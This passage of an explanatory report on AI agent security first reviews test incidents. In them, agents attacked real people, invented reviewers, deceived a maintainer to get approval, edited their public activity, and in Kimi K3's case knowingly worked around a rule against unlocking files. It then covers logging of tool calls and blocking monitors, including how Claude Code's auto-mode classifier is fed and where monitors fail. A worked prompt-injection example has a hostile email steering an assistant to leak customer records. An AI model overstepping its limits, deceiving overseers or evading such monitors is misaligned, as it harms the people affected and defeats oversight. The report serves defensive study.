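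AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence at a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to keep away from real people because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

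Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters. That seems right about the attacks, since AISI had asked the agents to attack something. It is less convincing about the agent's inventing reviewers, because AISI says it did not anticipate how severe that behavior would be. The setting also limits what anyone can conclude about ordinary use. The public can't get these models in this configuration, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that the people were real, or to what extent it thought they were part of an exercise.

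### Poor judgement or a goal of its own?

One reading of these cases is that models are pursuing the assigned task but misjudge which actions are allowed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The other reading is that a model takes unauthorised actions to serve a goal its user never gave it.

An explicit prohibition helps test the first reading, because a model that merely misunderstood its permission should stop when the rule is clear. Lim and Neo repeated their 100 locked-file runs with a project rule that read-only files must not be edited or unlocked. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 runs. In one, it called the rule a "hard constraint" in its reasoning and then looked for ways around it. In another, it changed the file's permissions, then reread the rule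 and left the contents alone.

In the run where Kimi K3 recognised the rule and set out to get around it, the model was still trying to make the change that the user had asked for. It may have registered the limit but given the task more weight. Misunderstanding can't explain the run, and the run isn't evidence of a separate goal. AISI's test can't show whether Mythos 5 did the same, because nobody had given it the prohibition. Repeating the test with the prohibition, on a simulated internet, could help answer this.

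A model with a goal of its own would take steps that didn't help with the assigned task or that harmed it, hide those steps from the person it was working for, and pursue the same aim in unrelated tasks. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer to get approval for its attack, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. This favours the first reading or the intermediate one, but it isn't conclusive, because a model with a hidden goal might also do its assigned work well until it had a better opportunity.

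In its March 2026 account, Anthropic wrote of misaligned models, "We don't currently see this in practice." The company's position has since changed. In July, after Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during other security tests, Anthropic still described the incidents as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure, according to Fortune (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed those incidents together with AISI's. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as naming two alignment issues alongside the operational failure: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

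Neither of these quite matches the fourth cause as Anthropic defined it in March, because the narrow task came from the testers. They don't fit comfortably under overeagerness either, because Anthropic had described that as involving no hostile reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it was fixing or removing training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before a model's release "remains challenging".

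## Where can a tool call be observed, and what does each record show?

The same `send_mail` call can have several causes, and a malicious tool or someone with a stolen credential can send mail without any such call from the model. To tell these cases apart, the shop has to compare records from different points along a call's route. There are six such points, and none shows both why the model made a call and what the call did.

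### The six records

The application resends the whole conversation in every round, so the *model provider* has the staff member's request, the tool definitions, the earlier results and the model's new call. The provider's terms determine how much of this it keeps and for how long. Its log may be the only detailed record of calls to tools that run on its own servers.

The *framework* can record the same material inside the shop's application. LangChain runs *callbacks*, functions the developer supplies, whenever a model or tool starts, finishes or fails. LangChain's tracing service, LangSmith, assembles these events into a *trace*, the ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls and results. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a trace covers only what the framework exposes. If a tool runs a program, the trace shows the command but not what the program did.

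An *MCP gateway* is a server that a company puts between its MCP clients and the remote servers they use. It can keep one log for agents built on different frameworks. The *network* and the *operating system* keep lower-level records of connections, programs and files. The last record is the *audit log* of the service that carries out the action, in this case the mail service.

The table assumes that the provider, the framework and the gateway store full content and that the tool runs on a remote MCP server.

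| Record | User's request | Model's stated reason | Tool name | Arguments | Result | Credential used | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's log | Yes | If the model gives one | Yes | Yes | Once the application sends it back | No | No |
| Framework trace | Yes | If the model gives one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a developer adds it | No |
| MCP gateway | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The one the client presents | No |
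| Network, encrypted | No | No | No | No | No | No | Only that data went to an address |
| Operating system | No | No | Only programs | Only those of programs | No | Only the system account | Files, programs and connections on that machine |
| Receiving service's audit log | No | No | Only its own operation | As they arrived | Yes | Yes | Yes, within that service |

The model's stated reason is weaker evidence than the rest of its row. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of forensic work on agent logs, says that a tool log can establish which argument the agent submitted and what the tool returned, while an explanation records only what the agent wrote about it.

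### Why the network shows so little

A gateway or network monitor can't log a model's calls to a local MCP server, because the messages never leave the machine. The Model Context Protocol specifies that the client and server exchange them through the server's standard input and output. A local mail tool still has to connect to the mail service, but that traffic comes from the tool's code and doesn't show the model's call.

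A remote server receives each call as a web request, normally encrypted with TLS, the protocol used for `https` addresses. An ordinary proxy forwards the encrypted bytes, so it can log the destination, the time and the amount of data, but it can't read the arguments.

Since its July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to copy the method and the tool's name into two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so that gateways and monitoring tools can inspect a request without reading its body. TLS encrypts the headers too, so an ordinary proxy can't read them. A gateway can read them because it decrypts the request and then opens its own connection to the server.

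The arguments stay in the body unless the server's operator marks a parameter for copying into a header. A gateway that logs only headers would therefore record that somebody called `send_mail`, but not who received the mail. It might also record the wrong tool if the header and the body disagreed. Servers on the new version must reject requests with this mismatch, but those on older versions may not check for it. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, gateways that enforce rules on these headers should therefore reject requests from older versions.

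### Recording inside the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the encryption problem by recording on the agent's own machine. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It copies the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption and after decryption, and separately records which programs the agent starts, which files it opens and which connections it makes.

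AgentSight links a model's reply to a later event by checking whether the process behind the event descends from the agent, whether the event followed the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the reply and the event contain the same file name, address or command. In one test, instructions planted on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model recognised the attack. AgentSight slowed three ordinary programming tasks by 2.9% on average, although the researchers ran each task only three times.

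Timing and process ancestry no longer help link an effect to an agent when the effect comes much later. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that schedules a job, which the operating system runs an hour later, after the agent has exited. LangSmith would record that the agent scheduled the job, but not that the job ran. AgentSight does not record the job because the job's process doesn't descend from the agent.

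AgentLoupe, a tool built by Bao and colleagues, labels every file the agent writes to identify the model exchange that led to it. Any process that later opens the file inherits the label. In two case studies, these labels connected a delayed action to the exchange that caused it. The tool increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0% on three tasks. The researchers haven't measured how often labels go missing or spread to unrelated processes, so a missing label isn't evidence that an agent had no part in an event.

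These tools are most useful for agents that run commands and add much less for the shop, where the important effects happen inside the mail service.

### One wrong mail

Suppose a staff member at a shop asks the assistant to answer the unread mail, and at 14:05 on a Tuesday the details of order 4416 go to `stranger@example.org`. The shop connects to its mail provider's remote MCP server through a gateway.

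The model provider's log contains the staff member's request, the twelve emails and a `send_mail` call with the stranger's address, which also appears in the twelfth email. The LangSmith trace contains all of this and the tool's final reply that it sent the message. The gateway's log contains the `send_mail` call, its result and the shop's credential. It also contains the twelve emails, because `read_mail` went through the gateway, but not the staff member's request, so it doesn't show whether the staff member supplied the address.

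The network log shows a few kilobytes going to the mail provider at 14:05. The operating system's log shows that the assistant's process opened the connection and that no unfamiliar program was running. The mail service's audit log records the account, the actual recipient, a message ID and the time at which the recipient's server accepted the mail.

To explain the mail, the shop needs the framework trace and the mail service's audit log. (The provider's log can replace the trace if the shop can get it.) Comparing the two narrows down the cause:

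| Mail service's audit log | Framework trace | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Mail to the stranger | A call with the stranger's address | Where the model got the address |
| Mail to the customer, with the stranger as an extra recipient | A call with only the customer's address | The tool's code |
| Mail to the stranger | No such call | A stolen credential, another program with the same credential, or a gap in the trace |
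| No such mail | A call to the stranger, with a reply that the mail was sent | A false reply from the tool, or a different mail service |

The fake Postmark package would produce the second row, and a theft like the one from Drift's customers would produce the third.

Here the first row applies, so the next step is to search the conversation for the address. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* tests a similar procedure on 64 cases from saved agent runs. The procedure checks whether a value, such as the account number in a bank transfer, appears in the user's own request, and lists the earlier outside records that contain it. In the shop's case, the address appears only in the twelfth email, which makes an injection likely. But an ordinary complaint would also contain its sender's address, and the model could have answered the wrong person by mistake, so someone still has to read the email.

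If the address appears in no message, the model may have invented it or taken it from a tool definition. In Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment, the hostile text was in the description of a tool that never ran. A trace that stores descriptions only for the tools that ran would omit that text.

### What a security record should contain

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs report about how they run, has published conventions for AI software. It calls the record of each operation a *span*. The right-hand column below uses the version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* from before the conventions moved to their own repository.

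| Field | What to store for the wrong mail | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the call started and ended | Yes |
| Session | An identifier shared by every step of the task | Conversation ID, on the span for the model's reply |
| Person | The signed-in staff member | No field on the tool span |
| Agent | The assistant's name, model and prompt version | Model on one span, agent on another, no prompt version on the tool span |
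| Credential | An identifier for the key, never the key itself | No field on the tool span |
| Tool and version | `send_mail`, the package version and a hash of its definition | Name and description, but no version |
| Arguments | The recipient and subject, with the body encrypted elsewhere | Optional |
| Origin of inputs | The message in which the recipient's address first appeared | No field on the tool span |
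| Decision | Allowed or blocked, under which version of which rule, and who approved it | No field on the tool span |
| Outcome | The mail service's message ID and whether it accepted the mail | An error type after a failure, otherwise an optional result |

The mail service's message ID lets an investigator match the trace to the service's log without relying on timestamps. The shop needs the package version because a tool's code can change while its description stays the same, as happened with `postmark-mcp`. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends storing the version of the policy that allowed the call, since the rules may have changed by the time of the investigation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds an approval ID and a count of executions, which would reveal that one approval had covered forty emails.

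The origin of a tool call's inputs is the hardest field to fill in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that linking inputs to their sources takes the most resources of any part of a log to record and search at scale. Matching text can trace an email address to its source, but not a summary that combines several messages.

OpenTelemetry designed these conventions mainly for running and debugging software, which explains some of the gaps. It tells developers of recording software not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A shop that kept the defaults would know that `send_mail` ran at 14:05 but not who received the mail. LangSmith records inputs and outputs unless a developer hides them, so it would normally show the recipient. It doesn't identify the signed-in staff member or the credential the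 tool used, though a developer can add both as metadata.

The format is also changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the separate repository, set up in June, still had no official release on 21 August. A company can use the conventions now but should expect to update its searches when field names change.

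### Linking a call to a person

If five staff members use the assistant and it sends all their email through one account, the mail service's log can't show whose task led to a particular email. The application has to record who is signed in and attach an identifier to every later step.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't automatically link client and server logs. Its July version removed the session ID, which investigators could have used to group calls in server logs. Developers can instead put OpenTelemetry's trace identifier in the `traceparent` field, which MCP now documents. The client and server then store the same identifier, so an investigator can join their logs.

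Clients should also send their name and version with each request, but a program can put any name there. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the request's identity is in its `Authorization` header. If that header contains a token for the shared account, the token identifies the shop's assistant, not the person using it.

### Who could have changed the log?

An attacker or an agent with access to a log may be able to change it. Similarly, Mythos 5 edited its public activity in AISI's test, and the Drift attacker deleted the export jobs.

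A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one in which every entry contains a hash computed from its own contents, its sequence number and the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contentsₙ)

Changing one entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards. To detect this, the operator has to store the latest hash somewhere that person can't write to. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log kept on the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

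A hash chain also can't show that an entry was never written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. With a sample of 28, the outside log's true detection rate could be as low as about 90%, and real gaps may differ from the planted ones. Even so, the result suggests that the mail service's log is a better check on whether the trace is complete than extra protection for the trace itself.

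Making a log tamper-evident takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for hash-chained logs. A run of 5,000 tool calls, roughly the most that LangChain's default limit allows, would need about 2.6 megabytes. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each call before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record, or about 42 seconds over the same 5,000 calls. Storing and protecting the emails and order records takes more resources.

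### What a trace exposes

A full trace of the shop's assistant contains customers' emails, addresses and purchases, along with any passwords they have pasted into their messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log is a high-value target for this reason. A developer might limit each customer to their own 12 orders but give every engineer access to traces containing every customer's orders.

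For sensitive data in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace, so that the company can set separate access rules. The shop's engineers could then look into slow calls without reading the emails. An investigator would need permission to open them.

Deleting personal data conflicts with keeping an unbroken log. *aiAuthZ* allows both by encrypting the content and computing the log's chain from digests of it. After the retention period, the system clears the encrypted content and keeps the digests, so the chain still verifies. This works well for the text of an email but less well for short, guessable values. If the digest of an email address is computed without a secret, anyone who suspects a particular address can check the guess by computing its digest and comparing it with the one in the log.

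### What the law and the standards ask for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring after the system is on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The Act doesn't require a hash chain or, for most systems, specific log fields.

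High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. They also aren't in force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they are postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have separate EU safety rules, such as machinery.

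The US standards institute NIST gives a more concrete list in *Special Publication 800-53*, its catalogue of security controls. An audit record should establish what happened, when and where, its source, its outcome and the identity of those involved. The catalogue also includes controls for protecting logs from unauthorised changes. It was written for information systems in general, and its basic list doesn't include which email or document supplied a tool call's argument.

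The 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends logging and monitoring both a model's tools and the systems those tools act on. For the wrong mail, that means keeping the trace and the mail service's audit log.

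## How does a system decide whether a call may run?

The shop can learn from the mail service's audit log that the details of order 4416 went to a stranger, but only after the email has been sent. To prevent the leak, software has to examine the `send_mail` call after the model writes it and before the tool runs. Software that does this is called a *blocking monitor*.

Since the 1970s, computer security has had a standard for this kind of checkpoint, called the *reference monitor*. It has three properties:

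- Every request to use a protected resource passes through it.
- The programs it guards can't alter it.
- It is small enough for people to check that it works.

A restriction in the assistant's prompt has none of these properties, because it works only if the model follows it. Security specialists from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software for running agents in which the model only proposes a call and the application around it authorises or refuses the call. They don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

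Agents make all three properties hard to achieve. A check in the shop's own code never receives calls that run on the model provider's servers, and a gateway never receives calls to a local tool. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own permission settings. If a language model does the checking, nobody can verify it by reading it through, as they could with a short rule-checking program.

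### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor compares each call with a list of rules. Under *default deny*, it blocks every call that no rule allows. The AWS and SANS guidance calls default deny at the point of the tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents. An *allowlist* names what may run, and conditions on the arguments narrow it further. For the shop, one rule could look like this:

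```
default: block

rule reply_to_customers
    tool:   send_mail
    allow:  if "to" is in customer_addresses
    else:   block, and return the reason to the model
```

The hostile email asks the assistant to send other customers' records to `stranger@example.org`. That address isn't in the customer list, so the monitor blocks the call, however persuasive the email was. The same rule blocks a legitimate message to the courier until somebody adds the courier's address. It also fails if the attacker gets onto the list by buying something cheap, and it doesn't stop the assistant from promising any customer an unapproved refund.

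Developers can write such rules in an existing *policy language*, a notation for stating who may do what. The guidance names Cedar and Open Policy Agent, which companies use to control access to other software. Researchers have also built policy languages specifically for agents.

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule consists of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also end the run, carry out a prepared action, or have the model reconsider. AgentSpec hooks into LangChain's loop before a call runs, after a result comes back and when the agent finishes. A call that matches no rule runs, so AgentSpec doesn't protect against dangers the developer forgot to write a rule for.

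Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by an agent that writes and executes Python. In their published counts, however, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run in response to risky instructions, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks, so the test shows that AgentSpec rules can describe these dangers but not that a developer would foresee them. The checks added only milliseconds.

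*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses default deny, with a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the calls the task should need. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can restrict its arguments to a value, a range or a text pattern. Ordinary code then checks every call, applying the "forbid" rules first. If it blocks a call, it normally returns an explanation so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

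The initial policy is often too narrow, because an agent learns what a task requires as it works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The agent finds out only after reading the email that it has to summarise other messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy therefore has to change during the run, when the model that rewrites it may have read an attacker's text.

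Progent handles this by comparing the old policy with the proposed one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if it allows nothing that the old policy blocked. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, does the comparison. Anything that expands the agent's permissions needs approval from a person or from a setting that the user has chosen. An injected email can therefore fool the model that writes the policy without silently gaining a new permission.

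On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with a setting that approved every expansion of the policy, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates needed such a review.

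The shop's task, "Answer the unread mail", is awkward for this design because it doesn't name any recipients. If the initial policy allows only `read_mail`, somebody has to approve the replies as an expansion of the policy. If it allows replies to anyone, the call that sends the stolen records also passes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the general criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver can prove that a new policy is no broader than the old one, but it can't determine whether the old one was too broad.

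*AgentGuard*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), moves the decision to a separate server. A small client in the agent's software reports each call to the server, which replies whether it may run. The server can apply fixed rules, consult a model or ask a person. Its rules are *attribute-based*, meaning they can refer to facts such as the agent's identity and trust level, the tool, the destination address and the earlier calls in the session. The shop could use the session history to block mail to any outsider after the assistant has looked up several customers' orders.

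An agent can't easily edit rules that are on another machine, which helps with the second property of a reference monitor. But the client, which runs beside the agent, still has to carry out the server's decision. Luo and colleagues say that connecting an agent takes about ten lines of code. They don't report how many harmful calls AgentGuard stops.

### A second model as judge

Fixed rules can't easily express "do only what the user asked for". Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic built for programming, gives that judgement to a second model. A call goes through these steps:

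1. Claude Code immediately allows tools on a fixed list that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Users can add their own exceptions, but auto mode suspends those that would let the agent run any code it likes.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. For everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a one-word answer, to block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
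4. If the answer is to block, the same model examines the same material again and reasons about it before it decides. This second check removes most false alarms, though it also lets through a few more dangerous calls.
5. After an allowed call has run, a separate filter scans the result for injected instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning for the agent before passing the result on.
6. After a blocked call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After 3 blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

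The quick check saves computation because most calls need no lengthy reasoning. The second check also takes less computation than it would on its own, because the two prompts differ only in their final instruction and the system can reuse most of the work from the first.

The classifier's prompt has a fixed part and three parts that users can change. The fixed part tells the classifier to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier must assess the script's contents and not just the command that starts it. In the other three parts, users list the systems they trust, what to block and any exceptions. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in. It has more than twenty rules on what to block, including one against changing the agent's own permission settings.

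The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of the calls. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent's justifications, such as a statement that the user agreed to the action earlier, can't influence the classifier. It removes the results because they can contain injected instructions, for example in an email, that could redirect the classifier as well as the agent.

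When Anthropic included the prose and the results, the classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour, possibly because the longer record was harder to read and contained the agent's own account of what it was doing. With only the calls included, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never named it, the classifier can't distinguish a job the agent found in a search from one it made up. Users often name the files and branches they care about in a programming session, but in the shop almost every useful value comes from a tool result.

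For the unwanted `send_mail`, a classifier of this kind would receive the request to answer the unread mail, the lookups of orders 4416, 4415 and 4414, and a message to `stranger@example.org` containing three people's details. It would probably block the message, because one recipient shouldn't need three customers' records. A reply about a single order is harder to judge, because the call would look much the same whether the recipient was the customer or an impostor. The staff member named neither, and the classifier couldn't read the emails to compare. The shop would have to supply some of the missing information from its own database, such as whether the recipient's address matches the order.

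This approach can catch the unapproved refund. No fixed rule about recipients would stop a promise to a real customer, but a model can read the message body and detect that nobody authorised a refund. Its decision is still a judgement, so the same call may pass on another day. The design gives up the third property of a reference monitor to gain the ability to interpret what the user meant.

### Following the data

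A different approach is to prevent an outsider's text from determining which calls the system makes. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models, and several later systems build on this idea. A *privileged* model can call tools but doesn't read untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools.

Google DeepMind's *CaMeL* (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") turns this into a complete agent design. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software that carries out a program step by step, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. For the unread mail, the plan might be:

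```python
for mail in read_mail(unread=True):
    order_id = extract(mail, "order number the customer asks about")
    order = query_orders(order_id)
    reply = write_reply(mail, order)
    send_mail(to=mail.sender, body=reply)
```

Here `extract` and `write_reply` use the quarantined model. The hostile email still contains an instruction to send the records to `stranger@example.org`, but no step in the program sends mail to an address found in the text of a message. The quarantined model can only return a value, which the interpreter stores under the name `order_id` or `reply`, so it can't add such a step.

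The attacker can still change those values. If the email leads the quarantined model to return 4416, the program looks up another customer's order and sends the details to `mail.sender`, who is the attacker. The plan is what the staff member wanted, but the data in it is wrong. CaMeL therefore also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each call.

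This is taint tracking, so called because data from an untrusted source "taints" everything computed from it. Confidential data can carry labels too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine lists of permitted readers by keeping only the people who appear on all of them. Applied to the shop's reply, this gives:

| Value | If a real customer asks about their own order | If the attacker asks about order 4416 |
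|---|---|---|
| Who may read the email | The shop, the customer | The shop, the attacker |
| Who may read the order | The shop, the customer | The shop, the customer who placed order 4416 |
| Who may read the reply | The shop, the customer | The shop |
| `send_mail` to the email's sender | Allowed | Blocked |

This works even if no one recognises the attack. However, the shop has to label each order with its owner, and a genuine customer who writes from a different email address gets no answer.

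CaMeL's plan exists before any tool runs, so other software can check it as a whole. Nikolaou and colleagues do this for rules about the order of events, which a check on a single call can't easily express. In one of their examples, an agent may disconnect a computer from a network only if the response team has approved. Without their checker, a plan that lacks this approval might fail only at the end, after a long analysis. The checker rejects the plan at the start and returns the sequence of steps that would break the rule, so that the model can repair it. The shop could require approval before any refund in the same way. However, the checker simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

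*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a test of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that involved no attack, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had an interest in the comparison, and they had to adapt CaMeL to fit the benchmark, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. In the same test, at least 20 attacks, or 3.2%, succeeded against Progent, compared with the 1.0% that its own developers, Shi and colleagues, reported.

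A fixed plan makes a system somewhat less useful. For example, CaMeL's planning model can't follow a list of tasks in an email, because it has to write the program before the system reads the list. The same problem arises at the shop whenever a customer emails a request that the plan doesn't cover, such as changing an address and cancelling one of two orders.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft tried to recover some of this flexibility with a system called *FIDES*. Its main model still chooses each step after seeing earlier results. FIDES labels each result as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it, and the conversation takes on the strictest labels of everything the model has read. To prevent one hostile email from making the whole conversation untrusted, FIDES can store the email outside the conversation and give the model only a reference to it. A quarantined model can then answer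 limited questions about the email. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", an instruction in the email can hardly reach the main model through them.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so the protection comes from the checks rather than a more careful model. With the checks on, FIDES running on GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. The gain was 16% with o1, a model that reasons before answering. The researchers assumed that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so these results don't cover tool poisoning.

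These designs also cost more to run because they use more tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors charge for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent used. The FIDES version added 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

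### Has a widely used product adopted it?

Microsoft has added FIDES to two developer products as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May for Agent Framework, the company's library for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal. GitHub's MCP server can also label its results if the developer requests it. Copilot CLI applies policies to only some of that server's tools and doesn't yet apply them to other MCP servers.

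The Agent Framework announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. A stranger's report contains an instruction to open a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The model may follow the instruction, and the framework lets it open the file. But the contents are labeled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment.

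The labels depend on developers applying them correctly. Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes the protection without warning. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted, which would be equivalent to default deny. It also acknowledges that the strict labels can restrict more than necessary, because a single untrusted message affects the rest of the run unless the developer removes that message.

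CaMeL would also need more work before a company could rely on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that Python, even in a restricted form, has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. This matters for the third property of a reference monitor, because people can check a small interpreter only if the language it runs is simple enough to reason about. Nikolaou and colleagues have since shown that software can check some properties of these plans in advance, but CaMeL must still check at run time any rules that depend on actual values or readers.

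### Asking a person

A monitor can also hold a call until somebody approves it. Claude Code does this by default before it runs commands or changes files. AgentSpec, Progent, AgentGuard and Microsoft's version of FIDES can all refer a call to a person when their other checks are inconclusive.

LangChain's approval step uses the middleware and the checkpointer described earlier. The developer lists the tools that need approval. When the model writes a call to one of them, the middleware interrupts the run before the tool executes. The checkpointer saves the waiting call with the conversation, so a call written at night can wait until morning. Once a person has decided, the application resumes the run. The tool executes if the person approved the call; otherwise, the model receives a refusal and can try something else.

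The saved call needs protection while it waits. Otherwise somebody could change it, and the call that runs might not be the one that was approved. A flaw like the one Porat found in LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer could allow this. The shop's facts can also change overnight, for instance if the customer cancels the order before anyone approves the reply.

What the person can catch depends on what the prompt displays. In Invariant Labs' experiment, Cursor's dialog didn't show the stolen key. For the shop, a useful prompt would look more like this:

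```
Tool:      send_mail
To:        stranger@example.org
Source:    address found in email 12, not in the staff member's request
Body:      names, addresses and purchases from orders 4416, 4415 and 4414
Reason:    the recipient did not place any of these orders
           [ Approve ]   [ Reject ]
```

A staff member who reads this will almost certainly reject the call. If the approval prompt showed only the tool's name and the first line of the message, the same person might well approve it, since the assistant is supposed to send mail all day.

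A system needs the other methods to fill in the "Source" and "Reason" lines. The approval prompt in Microsoft's Agent Framework names the tool and the label that caused the block. In a separate prototype for the workplace chat service Teams, the policy compares the people allowed to read a message with the members of the channel it would go to. If the text came from an untrusted context and some members aren't allowed to read it, the prompt lists who would gain access. The reviewer can then decide whether those people should see the message, which is easier than deciding whether a call looks safe in general.

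Frequent approval prompts make people less attentive. Anthropic built auto mode partly because users who had to approve every step stopped paying close attention. The AWS and SANS guidance therefore lets actions with minor consequences run without human review if the system is highly confident that they are safe, but requires review for actions with serious consequences regardless of the system's confidence.

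The shop could use a fixed rule that lets the assistant reply about an order only to the address on that order. This would stop the theft of order 4416 without needing a model or a person to check the message. A second model could find messages that promise money, and a staff member would decide whether to approve them. The shop probably doesn't need CaMeL for such a narrow job. The case for CaMeL is stronger for a general office assistant, because its developers can't list the acceptable recipients in advance.

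| Way of deciding | What it needs to know in advance | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Which tools, recipients and values are acceptable | Milliseconds | Blocks a legitimate call that nobody foresaw, or allows a harmful one that fits the rule |
| A second model as judge | What the user asked for, which systems to trust and what counts as dangerous | A short model call, and a longer one if the first answer is to block | Treats a vague request as permission for a drastic step |
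| Following the data | Where each piece of data comes from and who may read it | Little for the label check, but often extra model calls | Blocks useful work because one untrusted or private item has affected everything after it |
| Asking a person | Which calls to hold; the person also has to understand the task | Seconds to hours | Approves without reading |

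## How many dangerous calls do monitors and human reviewers stop?

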